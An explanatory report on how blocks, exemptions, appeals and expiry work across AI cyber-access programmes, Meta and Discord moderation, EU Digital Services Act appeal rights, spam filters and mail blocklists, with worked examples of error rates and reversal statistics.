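With Daybreak Blue, a user gets fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. Red also gives access to specialised cyber models, though the newest needs separate approval. OpenAI leaves the exemption off by default, so an approved user in Codex has to switch it on before making a request. This is a useful limit because the same person's unrelated requests still go through the ordinary checks.

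All three of Anthropic's tiers include its most capable models, but with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists activities that remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and a firm that tests its clients' systems needs further approval. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to check for misuse. The guard still has decisions to make under this kind of exemption, because a verified tester can attack a system without the owner's permission.

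An individual who applies to Anthropic for an exemption may have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm needs proof such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a security flaw. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team Access decisions currently take longer. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. Because of these waits, a researcher with an urgent security problem may still need an override.

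Both companies attach conditions to continued access. An individual can lose Daybreak approval by disabling OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, no longer having a qualifying physical security key or moving to an ineligible plan. The account then returns to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A user who fixes the security settings must still verify their identity again and reapply for the exemption, with no guarantee of approval.

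Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. From 15 December 2026 it will require Defense Access members to use phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. In Anthropic's developer console, exceeding a tier's user limit (75 people for Red Team Access) suspends the exemption for every workspace until the organisation is back within the limit.

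These conditions make sense because a stolen account with an exemption would be valuable to a criminal. However, a security key shows only that the account is well protected, not that the owner still does the work that justified the exemption. A periodic check would help confirm that the work continues.

Users can also lose exemptions through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no assurance of regaining access. Rechecking people whom a faulty process had approved is reasonable, but OpenAI could have let them keep limited access during the review unless it had a specific reason for concern.

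Verified access reduces the need for appeals but can't replace them. Some legitimate researchers will never qualify, since Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These researchers still face the ordinary guard, and their work still looks like abuse. Approved members may also be blocked by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges this, and OpenAI asks users to report such blocks.

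### How much to tell a banned user

OpenAI's support staff won't give details of the checks behind a failed Daybreak verification, and they can't override the result. OpenAI doesn't explain this secrecy on its help page. The usual argument for it is that abusers who learn which signal triggered a flag can avoid that signal next time. For example, if a company revealed that a certain number of scans per hour led to a ban, abusers would stay just below that number, while honest users would gain little.

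Affected users mostly ask for more basic things, such as a reason for the ban and a real review. In the forum thread *Open AI account blocked without clear reason*, one user compares it to being accused of breaking a law without being told which one. A developer in Kazakhstan writes in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI closed their organisation in March 2026 without naming a violation, rejected their appeal within a day and refused to consider another. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign, asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". These complaints are one-sided, and some of the users may have broken the rules.

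A company can name the rule and the approximate dates of the activity without revealing how it detected the violation. Google's notice to Noah came close to this by describing the suspected abuse but not the combination of inactivity and a new trial that had raised suspicion. Even a short reason helps an innocent user choose the right evidence. Someone accused of attacking a website can send the owner's written permission, and someone accused of using a stolen account can prove their identity.

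A company can more easily justify withholding a specific detail from a user if it would help people evade detection, and a reviewer can still examine that detail without showing it to the user. A notice that names no rule at all is harder to justify, because the user can't tell whether to dispute the facts, show that they had permission or change their behaviour.

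## Content moderation on large platforms

Social media companies ban accounts, as AI companies do, but most of their learned blocks apply to single posts. One mistaken block can affect many posts, as happened with a cartoon that imitates the crest of Colombia's national police and shows three officers beating a figure on the ground. A user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Meta removed it in January 2022 because it matched an image in the company's bank of material from criminal organisations. The image stayed in the bank despite 210 successful appeals.

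### How a matching bank works

Meta calls such a store a Media Matching Service bank. According to the Oversight Board, reviewers choose images for a bank and Meta converts each one into a hash, a string of data that serves as a fingerprint. Each bank applies to one policy, or part of one, and its instruction determines whether Meta deletes a matching post, covers it with a warning screen, or leaves it alone because reviewers have already cleared the image. Meta checks only new uploads against some banks. It also checks existing posts against others, which is presumably how it found a 16-month-old comment.

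An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel. To catch edited copies, platforms therefore use hashes that stay similar when the images look similar, and count an image as a match if its hash is close enough to a stored one. A looser limit catches more cropped or recoloured copies, but also more unrelated images. The mistake in the cartoon case was the decision to store the image. The matching itself seems to have worked properly, since the removed posts did contain that image.

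Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this bank, which works well against random mistakes. If each reviewer independently approved 2% of harmless images by mistake, both would approve the same one only once in 2,500 cases. But a crest showing armed men could easily mislead both reviewers for the same reason.

The appeals were much better evidence than the original decision. If the image had belonged in the bank and reviewers mistakenly restored 10% of properly removed posts, the first five appeals would all succeed about once in 100,000 cases. Reviewers can share a misunderstanding, so the real odds would be less extreme, but Meta had good reason to re-examine the image long before the 210th success. Re-examining a stored image takes very little work compared with reviewing hundreds of separate appeals.

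Appeals don't show how many posts a bad entry has removed. Meta gave the Board that number but didn't allow the Board to publish it. The post in the Board's case had only three views and no reactions when Meta removed it. Many other people may never have noticed that an old comment was gone.

### What the Board recommended and what Meta did

The Board recommended that Meta re-examine stored images when users often appeal the removals and most of those appeals succeed. It also recommended that Meta set a time limit for these reviews and publish how often harmless content ends up in the banks for each policy. The Board's ruling on the post was binding, but Meta could decline the recommendations.

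As of June 2023, Meta had accepted the first one in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Some of the teams that run banks already re-examined such images, and Meta expected more of them to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses a stored item after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough. A reviewer then decides whether to remove the item from the bank. For some established banks, Meta finds items with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours.

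A circuit breaker is a sensible design because pausing a block needs less evidence than deleting it. It suits a block on a political cartoon, where a few days without the block do little harm. For images of child abuse, keeping the block in place and reviewing it urgently would be safer.

Counting successful appeals can mislead, as the cartoon case shows. The user whose complaint reached the Board lost the first appeal because the reviewer applied a different rule, against incitement. A circuit breaker would count that loss as support for keeping the image stored, even though the reviewer hadn't relied on the reason for storing it. Meta could avoid this by recording separately whether the reviewer agrees with the original reason.

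When reviewers clear an image, Meta moves it to an "ignore" bank so that its systems don't remove it again. This works like a standing exemption, but for an image rather than a person. It can be too broad, because someone may later post a cleared image of violence with a caption that praises the violence.

Meta said that its standards on time limits would continue to differ between banks. It refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that later steps in the larger system may catch a bank's mistakes. This argument is reasonable for a bank that only sends posts to reviewers, but much less convincing for one that deletes posts automatically, as this one did.

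A stored image may also have come from another company. In a comment on the case, the digital rights group CDT (2022) noted that Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes of terrorist content, and that it was unclear whether Meta's own banks included those hashes. If a mistaken hash came from a shared database, deleting Meta's copy would leave the other companies' copies in place.

### How strikes expire

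When a platform removes a post, it often also records a strike against the account that posted it. Platforms restrict accounts that collect several strikes, but the strikes expire. The rules below come from Meta's *Counting strikes*, Meta's *Restricting accounts* and YouTube's help page on its community guidelines.

| | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Life of a strike | One year | 90 days |
| First violation | Strike, with a warning only | Usually a warning, which comes before any strike |
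| Later penalties | Limits on some features from the second strike; 1, 3, 7 and then 30 days without posting from the seventh to the tenth | One week without uploading for the first strike, two weeks for the second |
| Permanent removal | Possible if violations continue after repeated warnings and restrictions | Possible after three strikes in 90 days |
| Severe violations | Can disable the account at once | Can end the channel without a warning |

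Each strike expires separately, so a new one doesn't extend an old one. Suppose someone receives a strike every 46 days. On YouTube they would never have three within 90 days, although YouTube can still close a channel for repeated violations. They would receive eight strikes in a year and be unable to upload for about 15 weeks in total. On Facebook, where strikes last longer, the same eight would block them from posting for four days and limit their use of some features.

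A YouTube warning can outlast a strike. It expires only if the channel's owner completes a short training course and doesn't break the same policy for the next 90 days. If the owner never takes the course, the warning may remain indefinitely. Deleting the offending video doesn't remove a strike.

For most violations, Meta also doesn't count a strike if the post is more than 90 days old. For more severe violations, the limit is four years. If Meta removes several posts at once without a separate notice for each, it may count them as one strike. These rules are particularly useful with matching banks, since a new entry can match years of old posts. Without them, a user who had shared the cartoon ten times could go from a clean record to a 30-day restriction at once. The 90-day limit might not have protected this user, though, because Meta lists violations of its dangerous organisations policy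 among the more severe.

Some evidence supports treating early strikes lightly. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes don't break the rules again within 60 days. This figure includes only violations that Meta detected, and some of the earlier strikes were presumably mistakes. The figure also doesn't show whether a strike should last 90 days or a year.

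When a strike expires, it is cleared from the account's record, but Meta doesn't restore the post or remove the image from the bank. If a user shares a wrongly stored image again after the strike expires, Meta may remove it and issue a new strike. If an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and cancels both the strike and the restriction.

#### Clearing a strike without an appeal

When someone breaks an eligible rule for the first time, Meta lets them either appeal or complete a short exercise to remove the warning. Users can remove a warning this way once in 12 months. Severe violations, such as sexual exploitation and selling high-risk drugs, are not eligible. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that over 2.1 million Facebook users completed the exercise in the three months to 10 April 2025.

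The exercise spares users a penalty, but it can also hide mistaken removals. More than 80% of the 2.6 million Facebook users who started it answered a survey, and over 35% of those, more than 700,000 people in three months, said that Meta had misunderstood their post. Many of them may have been wrong, but anyone who took the exercise instead of appealing gave up the review that could have corrected the decision. Meta says it uses the survey to improve its products and policies. It could also re-examine a stored image when several such answers relate to it.

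#### Bans with no end date

The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* covers an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta permanently disabled after it posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban, but one of its concerns was that a permanent ban may be the only penalty available for serious violations apart from ordinary strikes. It suggested that a long suspension with an end date might be fairer where there are mitigating factors. It also found that Meta doesn't publish the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts before disabling them.

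Meta also didn't promptly review either of the two threats, which left the journalist exposed for longer. According to the Board, the delay was unfair to the account's owner too, since earlier action could have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

### Appeal rights in the European Union

In most countries, a platform can decide how its appeals work. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, sets minimum rules. Small companies are exempt from some of its duties.

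Article 17 requires a company to give the user a specific statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The company must identify the rule and the facts behind the decision, disclose whether software played a part, and explain how to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also state how long the restriction will last. A user who knows the rule and the end date can judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

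Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the process covers both false blocks and missed harms. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. The wording still allows software to handle much of the review and doesn't specify how closely a person must look at each case.

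Article 20 concerns the decision that the user complains about, and it doesn't expressly require the platform to re-examine a stored image that caused the removal. A platform could restore 210 posts one by one, as Meta did with the cartoon, and leave the image in its bank. A duty to trace each successful complaint back to the stored entry would close this gap.

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to outside bodies certified by national regulators. The platform must deal with the body in good faith, and normally pays the body's fees if the user wins. But the body's decision isn't binding, so the platform may refuse to restore the post or account. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes, so a decision may come too late for a post about an event next week.

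An appeal system also needs protection against abuse. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. The platform must consider how many such complaints a person has made, what share of their total these make up, how serious the abuse is and, where possible, what the person intended. Losing an appeal isn't enough to justify a suspension. The suspension is itself a temporary block, which is appropriate because someone who has made many bad complaints may later have a good one.

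### What reversal rates measure

The published reversal rates vary widely:

| Decisions under review | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Removals of the Colombian cartoon that users appealed | 215 | 98% |
| Decisions that users contested with platforms in the EU | 165 million | About 30% |
| First disputes decided by Appeals Centre Europe | 1,500 | Over 75% |
| Reported hate speech that platforms left up, reviewed by the same body | 1,400 | 70% |

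*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports nearly 50 million reversals across the EU, a figure the European Commission released in February 2026. Stanford Center for Internet and Society gives the result for the first 1,500 disputes, and Euronews (2026) gives the result for hate speech in the year to March 2026.

Like Anthropic's appeal figures, these rates leave out every decision that nobody contested, so none of them is the error rate of moderation as a whole. They also depend on how easy it is to appeal. If appealing takes one click, many people with weak cases will try it, which lowers the rate. A platform could therefore raise its rate by making its appeal form harder to find.

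One mistake can also appear in the figures many times. The 210 successful appeals over the cartoon all resulted from one bad decision about that image. If Meta had corrected the bank after the fifth successful appeal, it would have reported far fewer reversals while treating users better. A falling number of reversals could mean that a platform corrects its stored blocks faster, or that users have given up appealing.

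Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under Article 21, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to RTÉ, it received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. More than 12,000 were within its scope, and it decided more than 10,000. People who take a dispute to an outside body are probably more determined than most, and may have stronger cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists limits on what it accepts, such as a rule that users can dispute a removal or suspension only if it happened in the previous six months.

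TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the body's early reversal rate includes cases where the platform didn't send the disputed content and the user won by default. Suppose a body decides 1,000 disputes but receives the content in only 300. If it overturns half of those and rules for the user in the other 700, it will report a reversal rate of 85%, although it found a mistake in only half of the cases it could check.

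Missing content is a particular problem with account suspensions, where platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of cases, according to Appeals Centre Europe. A default win may still be fair to the user, since a company that can't support its decision shouldn't benefit from the lack of evidence. But it does little to help a platform find the fault, because nobody has determined whether the flag was right.

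Meta's error rate looks very different when measured as a share of removals than as a share of all content. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) cites a Meta executive's January 2025 estimate that 10–20% of the company's removals in the previous month may have been mistakes. It also cites a more recent Meta report that the company wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Both figures could be true. If Meta removed 5 out of every 1,000 posts and one of the five was harmless, 20% of its removals would be wrong, but only 0.1% of all posts would be affected.

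Quarterly averages can also hide short failures, and a low average does little to help users who wrongly lose their accounts during one. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

### Meta's use of AI for bans and appeals

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely more on advanced AI and less on outside contractors to enforce its rules. It promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

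Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta by June. For some types of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the company was moving too fast with too little oversight. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

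Many users complain that they can't reach a person. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. One affected user, Camille Hanson, runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

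Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, had a similar experience in September. SmarterArticles, citing Canadian news reports, reports that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She paid US$14.99 for a subscription because she believed it included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. It remains unclear why Meta disabled her accounts, but she suspects that somebody tried to hack them.

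*The New York Times* raised five banned accounts with Meta, including Hanson's. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, Meta concluded that two of the bans were mistakes, two followed hacks and one was justified. Journalists chose these cases, so the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. Meta also pointed out that its older tools made all five bans, so the cases aren't evidence against the new models. But that doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

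#### Why a more accurate model may still be a poor reviewer

The 13% figure is hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. If human reviewers got 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. That would be an improvement, and the cartoon case and the experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts both suggest that human review can't be assumed to be more accurate. But an appeal corrects a mistake only if the reviewer is right in a case that the first decision got wrong, and an average error rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

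If a model bans an account by mistake and then reviews the appeal with the same information, it will probably repeat the mistake. A second automated review can still be useful if it works differently from the first. For example, the second stage of Claude Code's guard reasons step by step. Meta could measure how well its automated reviews work by giving a random sample of rejected appeals to experienced reviewers who don't know the earlier result.

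New information may matter more than who reviews an appeal. Under the Board's principles for account bans, users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and platforms should prioritize human review in difficult cases. Hanson, for example, could have described her business in writing. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that the Board also recommended a dashboard showing a user's violations, AI's role in moderating their posts and how to appeal.

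An appeal against a ban should consider whether the account was hacked. Meta banned the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs an organisation that celebrates Juneteenth, over alleged child exploitation. She lives in Atlanta, and she later remembered that Meta had warned her of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. Meta considers the bans on the two hacked accounts correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. A reviewer who looked only at the posts would uphold such a ban every time, but the login records would show that the owner probably wasn't responsible. The right remedy would be to remove the hacker's posts and return the account.

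Meta already has some of this information. In its March announcement, it described an AI system that recognised an account takeover from a combination of a new location, a changed password and profile edits. Meta could add the same signals to the appeal file automatically, so that owners wouldn't have to discover and prove the hack themselves.

#### When an appeal comes too late

Even a quick correction can come too late. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. According to Wallace, the account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators were locked out for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity. The next day it said its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down.

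In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting his accounts before October's election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The measures it described to the electoral court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Such quick review is a good model for blocks that do most of their damage in the first few hours. Offering it only to prominent users is harder to defend, since a small business can also lose most of a season's sales in a day.

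### Discord's 8,400 mistaken bans

The chat platform Discord discovered in July 2026 that it had banned thousands of users for harmless pictures of grids. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that the pictures included chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. In its notice to one user, Discord alleged that a Minecraft screenshot was child sexual abuse material.

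Discord compares images with known harmful material and accepts near matches, so it expects some false flags. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes the company's explanation that a match should only have paused the user's uploads until a staff member had looked at the image, but a bug caused its systems to ban the account instead. GMX reports that the same bug kept the ban in place even after staff had reviewed and cleared the account.

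Discord's reviewers therefore seem to have done their job, but their favourable decisions didn't restore users' accounts. By contrast, the successful appeal over the cartoon restored the post. Users who appealed to Discord could have been asking for a decision that staff had already made.

The bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and another 200 over the weekend before Discord explained the problem. Even if the bans began on 1 May, they averaged nearly 130 a day, so the final weekend was no worse than usual. Public complaints, rather than a sudden rise in bans, seem to have alerted the company. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the mistakes affected roughly one in 24,000 and would barely have changed overall statistics.

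Discord could have found them with a much simpler check, by counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned. That number should always be close to zero, so even a few dozen would have revealed the fault. Any system that separates the reviewer's decision from the action that carries it out needs a similar check.

Once Discord had identified the bug, it could lift all the bans together, as OpenAI did with its mistaken suspensions in June, instead of judging 8,400 appeals separately. Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected, but X users disputed this in a note on its post. Discord may have missed some accounts or banned some for another reason.

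To stop more chessboard images from matching, Discord would have to find the stored item that resembles a grid, then remove it or require a closer match. Lifting the bans doesn't do this. If Discord fixed only the bug, people who posted grids would keep their accounts but still be unable to upload while they waited for a review.

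## Spam filters and mail blocklists

A spam filter that learns from users' clicks often has no single entry to delete when a click was mistaken, because it spreads what it learns from each message across all the words in that message. Undoing the mistake therefore takes more care than in an image bank, where the platform can delete the bad entry. Mail servers also use shared lists of suspect senders, which work more like image banks but have clearer conventions on expiry and removal.

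### How a filter learns from clicks

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to recognise spam before trying statistics. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection but also 1.2% of the good mail. Stricter rules caught more good mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he therefore proposed a filter that counts words instead.

The filter keeps one pile of spam and one of good mail, each with about 4,000 messages in Graham's case, and gives every word a spam score. In simplified form:

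word score = s / (s + g)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and g is the share of good messages that contain it. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

message score = P / (P + Q)

P is the product of the 15 scores, and Q is the product of 1 minus each score. The filter treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate messages.

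Users provide the examples through two delete buttons. "Delete as spam" adds a message to the spam pile, and ordinary deletion adds it to the good pile. Graham wanted every user to have separate word counts, which also means a mistaken click affects only one mailbox. Separate counts can also create exemptions. For example, Graham received many messages about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word "Lisp" helped a message get through. He had kept a list of such words by hand, and the filter found others he hadn't thought of.

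Graham's full formula counts each appearance of a word in good mail twice, because losing a good message is much worse for most people than receiving spam. It also ignores words that appear fewer than five times, but all five appearances can be in one message. If a user mistakenly deletes as spam a single email that mentions a new customer's name five times, the name gets a score of 0.99.

Graham also pointed out that false blocks become more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop checking what it catches. With fewer checks, people may also take longer to correct the filter's remaining mistakes.

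### Undoing a wrong lesson

Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 20 of 1,000 spam messages and 1 of 1,000 good ones. Its spam score is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.001), or about 0.95. But 19 of the 20 were real invoices filed as spam by mistake, and users now mark them "not spam". The filter can either copy or move those 19 messages to the good set.

The last column of the table shows what happens to a new invoice that would score 0.95 on its other words alone, perhaps because it mentions prices and payment.

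| What the filter does with the 19 messages | "Invoice" in the spam pile | "Invoice" in the good pile | Word score | Score of the new invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.95 | Over 0.99 |
| Copies them | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,019 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moves them | 1 of 981 | 20 of 1,019 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Users have corrected the filter 19 times. Copying the corrected messages into the good records while leaving them in the spam records makes the word "invoice" neutral, but the filter still blocks the new invoice. Moving the messages from the spam records to the good records brings the new invoice's score well below the 0.9 limit. Without removing the errors, it would take over 600 good messages containing "invoice" to bring the word's score down to 0.05. A correction must therefore remove the original error as well as add the right answer.

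Doubling the good counts, as Graham did, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. With doubling, the word would score 0.34 after copying, compared with 0.03 after moving.

To undo an error, the filter needs a record that it learned from the message, and under which label. If the provider has deleted the message and kept no record of its words, the filter can't subtract them. Graham's filter reads the whole message, including the technical headers, so wrongly marking a message as spam also counts against the sender's address and the servers that carried the mail. The correction has to cover those as well as the words in the body.

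Counting has an advantage here over LiSA's rules and Sangfor's retraining, because subtracting a message leaves the counts exactly as they would have been without it.

A filter that adds every message it blocks to its spam training data can reinforce its own mistakes, as can a guard that learns from its own refusals. Learning only from messages that a user has judged would be safer but slower.

### What senders learn from a spam click

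*Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011) describes how a mailbox provider uses a click on "report spam" in its own filter and also has a report sent to the sender or the sender's network. The report usually includes a copy of the message, and nobody reviews it before it arrives. For this purpose, spam is any message a recipient chooses to complain about, whatever the sender intended.

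| Who | What they learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox provider | Which senders its users complain about | Adjust its filter or block a sender |
| Bulk sender | Which message drew a complaint, and often from whom | Stop writing to that person or change its mailings |
| Sender's internet provider | That spam may be leaving its network | Look for hacked or fraudulent accounts |
| User who clicked | Usually nothing | Rescue the message later |

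Falk advises commercial senders to treat a complaint much like a request to unsubscribe, so a single click can create two learned blocks, one in the provider's filter and one on the sender's list of people not to contact. The sender has to judge how widely to apply the second block. A company that runs several mailing lists should probably remove the person from all of them, but a mailing service that works for many companies shouldn't block that person for every client.

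Some people complain by accident, by hitting the wrong button or marking a whole mailbox as spam. Falk still recommends assuming that anyone who complains wants no more mail, with a few exceptions. For example, if a customer reports an emailed airline ticket as spam, the airline should probably ignore the complaint and send the other tickets the customer ordered. For other mail tied to a service, the company can show a notice on its website saying that it has stopped sending mail and will resume if the customer asks. This is a good way to correct a block because the customer can see the notice even though the mail has stopped.

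A spam complaint can lead the provider to filter the sender's mail and the sender to stop mailing the user. The second block is easy to miss because the provider and the sender usually don't tell each other what they did about a complaint. If the user later rescues the message from the spam folder, the provider can correct its filter, but the sender may never hear about it. The user then gets no more mail from the sender, and none appears in the spam folder either.

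Not every provider sends individual reports. The industry group M3AAWG lists Gmail and Microsoft's SNDS service among those that provide aggregated data. Aggregation protects users' privacy, but a sender who learns only that complaints have risen can't tell whom to stop writing to. Senders still have good reason to investigate, because a provider may treat the reports as sufficient warning and block a sender that ignores them.

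Falk also describes spammers who create fake mailboxes and use them to report spam as legitimate, to offset complaints from real users. Providers may refuse to send complaint reports to a sender they suspect of this, but Falk recommends that they tell the sender how to appeal.

### Shared blocklists

A mail server can check a sender's IP address or domain against a shared blocklist while the message is still arriving. Lewis and Sergeant (2012) put the number of public lists at more than 700 in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*. A list's operator only publishes an opinion, and each mail server's administrator decides whether to refuse mail from a listed sender or count the listing as one sign of spam among several. Egressif's *DNSBL Directory* strongly recommends the second approach. This approach limits the damage from a mistaken entry because the server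 blocks a message only if other evidence also suggests spam.

Lewis and Sergeant say blocklist operators may use any criteria, as long as they publish and follow them. Some operators have listed people who insulted them, which Lewis and Sergeant accept if the operator discloses this. Operators should also disclose whether they list whole ranges of addresses based on evidence about a few, and record why they added each entry. They can withhold details that would help spammers, such as where the decoy mailboxes that catch spam are located.

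#### How long entries last

Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to treat entries as temporary, because an entry often outlasts the problem that caused it or the ownership of the address. The right lifetime depends on the kind of list:

- **Automated lists that detect spam quickly** can use very short lifetimes. If the spam resumes, the list soon catches the address again.
- **Lists of relatively stable facts**, such as domains that belong to known spammers, can keep entries for a very long time or until somebody requests removal and the operator has checked the case.
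- **Entries that people add by hand** need periodic review.

An operator can renew an entry if the problem continues, so a short lifetime doesn't have to mean a short block. In Lewis and Sergeant's experience, the error rate of some automated lists rises with the time since the list last detected spam from an address. This is a good reason to measure an entry's lifetime from the latest evidence rather than from the day the operator added it.

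A mail blocklist can let entries expire or remove them on request. SpamCop builds its list largely from users' reports and removes an address automatically about a day after the reports stop. Spamhaus runs several lists with different rules. For the SBL, its list of known spam sources, it normally expects the network responsible for the address to fix the problem and then request removal.

Automatic expiry suits an office computer that sends spam because of a virus. Once somebody cleans it, the office's mail recovers even if nobody there knows the list exists. But a professional spammer can wait a day and start again. Requiring a removal request makes this harder, although it leaves a small company, which may have inherited its address from a spammer, dependent on an internet provider that may be slow to ask.

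#### Getting off a list

Operators should answer removal requests within two days and must do so within seven, unless they have already told the person that further discussion won't help. They must also make sure their own list doesn't block the request, which can easily happen when the affected person has to write from the listed address. Lewis and Sergeant also rule out charging for removal, because a fee looks like extortion and gives the operator a reason to list innocent people.

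For blocklists with fast detection, the favoured policy is to remove an entry on request without asking questions. Suppose a list usually detects a spamming address within an hour. Releasing the wrong address then lets through about an hour of spam from one source, while an innocent sender is unblocked immediately and the operator avoids an argument. The operator can limit the number of requests and impose longer waits on addresses that keep returning to the list. This policy works because the harm is small and the list can detect the address again. It would be a bad policy for a block on deleting a company's only backup.

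#### Removing many entries at once

When the detector itself is faulty, Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to disconnect it, delete even slightly doubtful entries and publish a notice. One popular list has repeatedly removed every entry that a faulty detector produced. Bulk removal, like OpenAI's bulk reversal of mistaken suspensions in June, spares people from appealing one by one, but it works only if the operator has recorded which detector produced each entry.

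A blocklist can also fail as a whole. Some operators have shut down a list by making it block the entire internet, to force administrators to stop using it. Any server that still relied on the list to refuse mail would have refused all mail. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that operators give at least a month's warning before a shutdown and keep the list's domain name indefinitely, since a new owner could block whatever they liked. Anyone who uses somebody else's blocks should therefore check regularly that the source still works. A standard test is to look up the address 127.0.0.1, which a working list never includes.

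### Microsoft's allow and block entries

Organisations that use Microsoft's email service can overrule its filter through the Tenant Allow/Block List. An administrator can block a sender that the filter misses or allow one that it wrongly blocks. Microsoft's *New-TenantAllowBlockListItems* and Microsoft's *Manage allows and blocks in the Tenant Allow/Block List* give these lifetimes:

| Entry | Default lifetime | Alternatives |
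|---|---|---|
| Block on a sender, file or web address | 30 days | Up to 90 days, or no expiry |
| Block on an IP address or spoofed sender | No expiry | None |
| Allow for a sender, file or web address reported to Microsoft as clean | 45 days after last use | A fixed date up to 30 days after creation |
| Allow for a spoofed sender | No expiry | None |

A spoofed sender is one whose message appears to come from somebody else's address. The two "no expiry" rows deserve the most attention from administrators, because IP addresses change hands and nobody gets a reminder to review old entries.

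The 30-day default expiry limits the damage from a forgotten block. Blocking a domain also stops the organisation's own staff from writing to it, and if even one recipient of a message is at a blocked domain, nobody receives the message.

Microsoft records when each block last matched something, but the block ends on its fixed date even if the sender tried to deliver phishing mail the day before. Microsoft's filter still checks the mail after that, but the administrator presumably added the block because the filter had missed something. Renewing active blocks automatically would follow Lewis and Sergeant's advice more closely, although it would also renew mistaken blocks on busy senders. Sending the administrator a reminder might be better.

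#### Allows that lapse when nobody needs them

Microsoft removes an allow 45 days after it was last used. An allow counts as "used" only when the filter encounters the item and still classifies it as malicious (SehrishKhan, 2024, *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries*). Suppose an administrator allows a supplier on 1 July. The filter keeps classifying the supplier's mail as malicious until 29 July, then learns to classify it as clean. The allow was last used on 29 July, so Microsoft removes it on 12 September and sends an alert.

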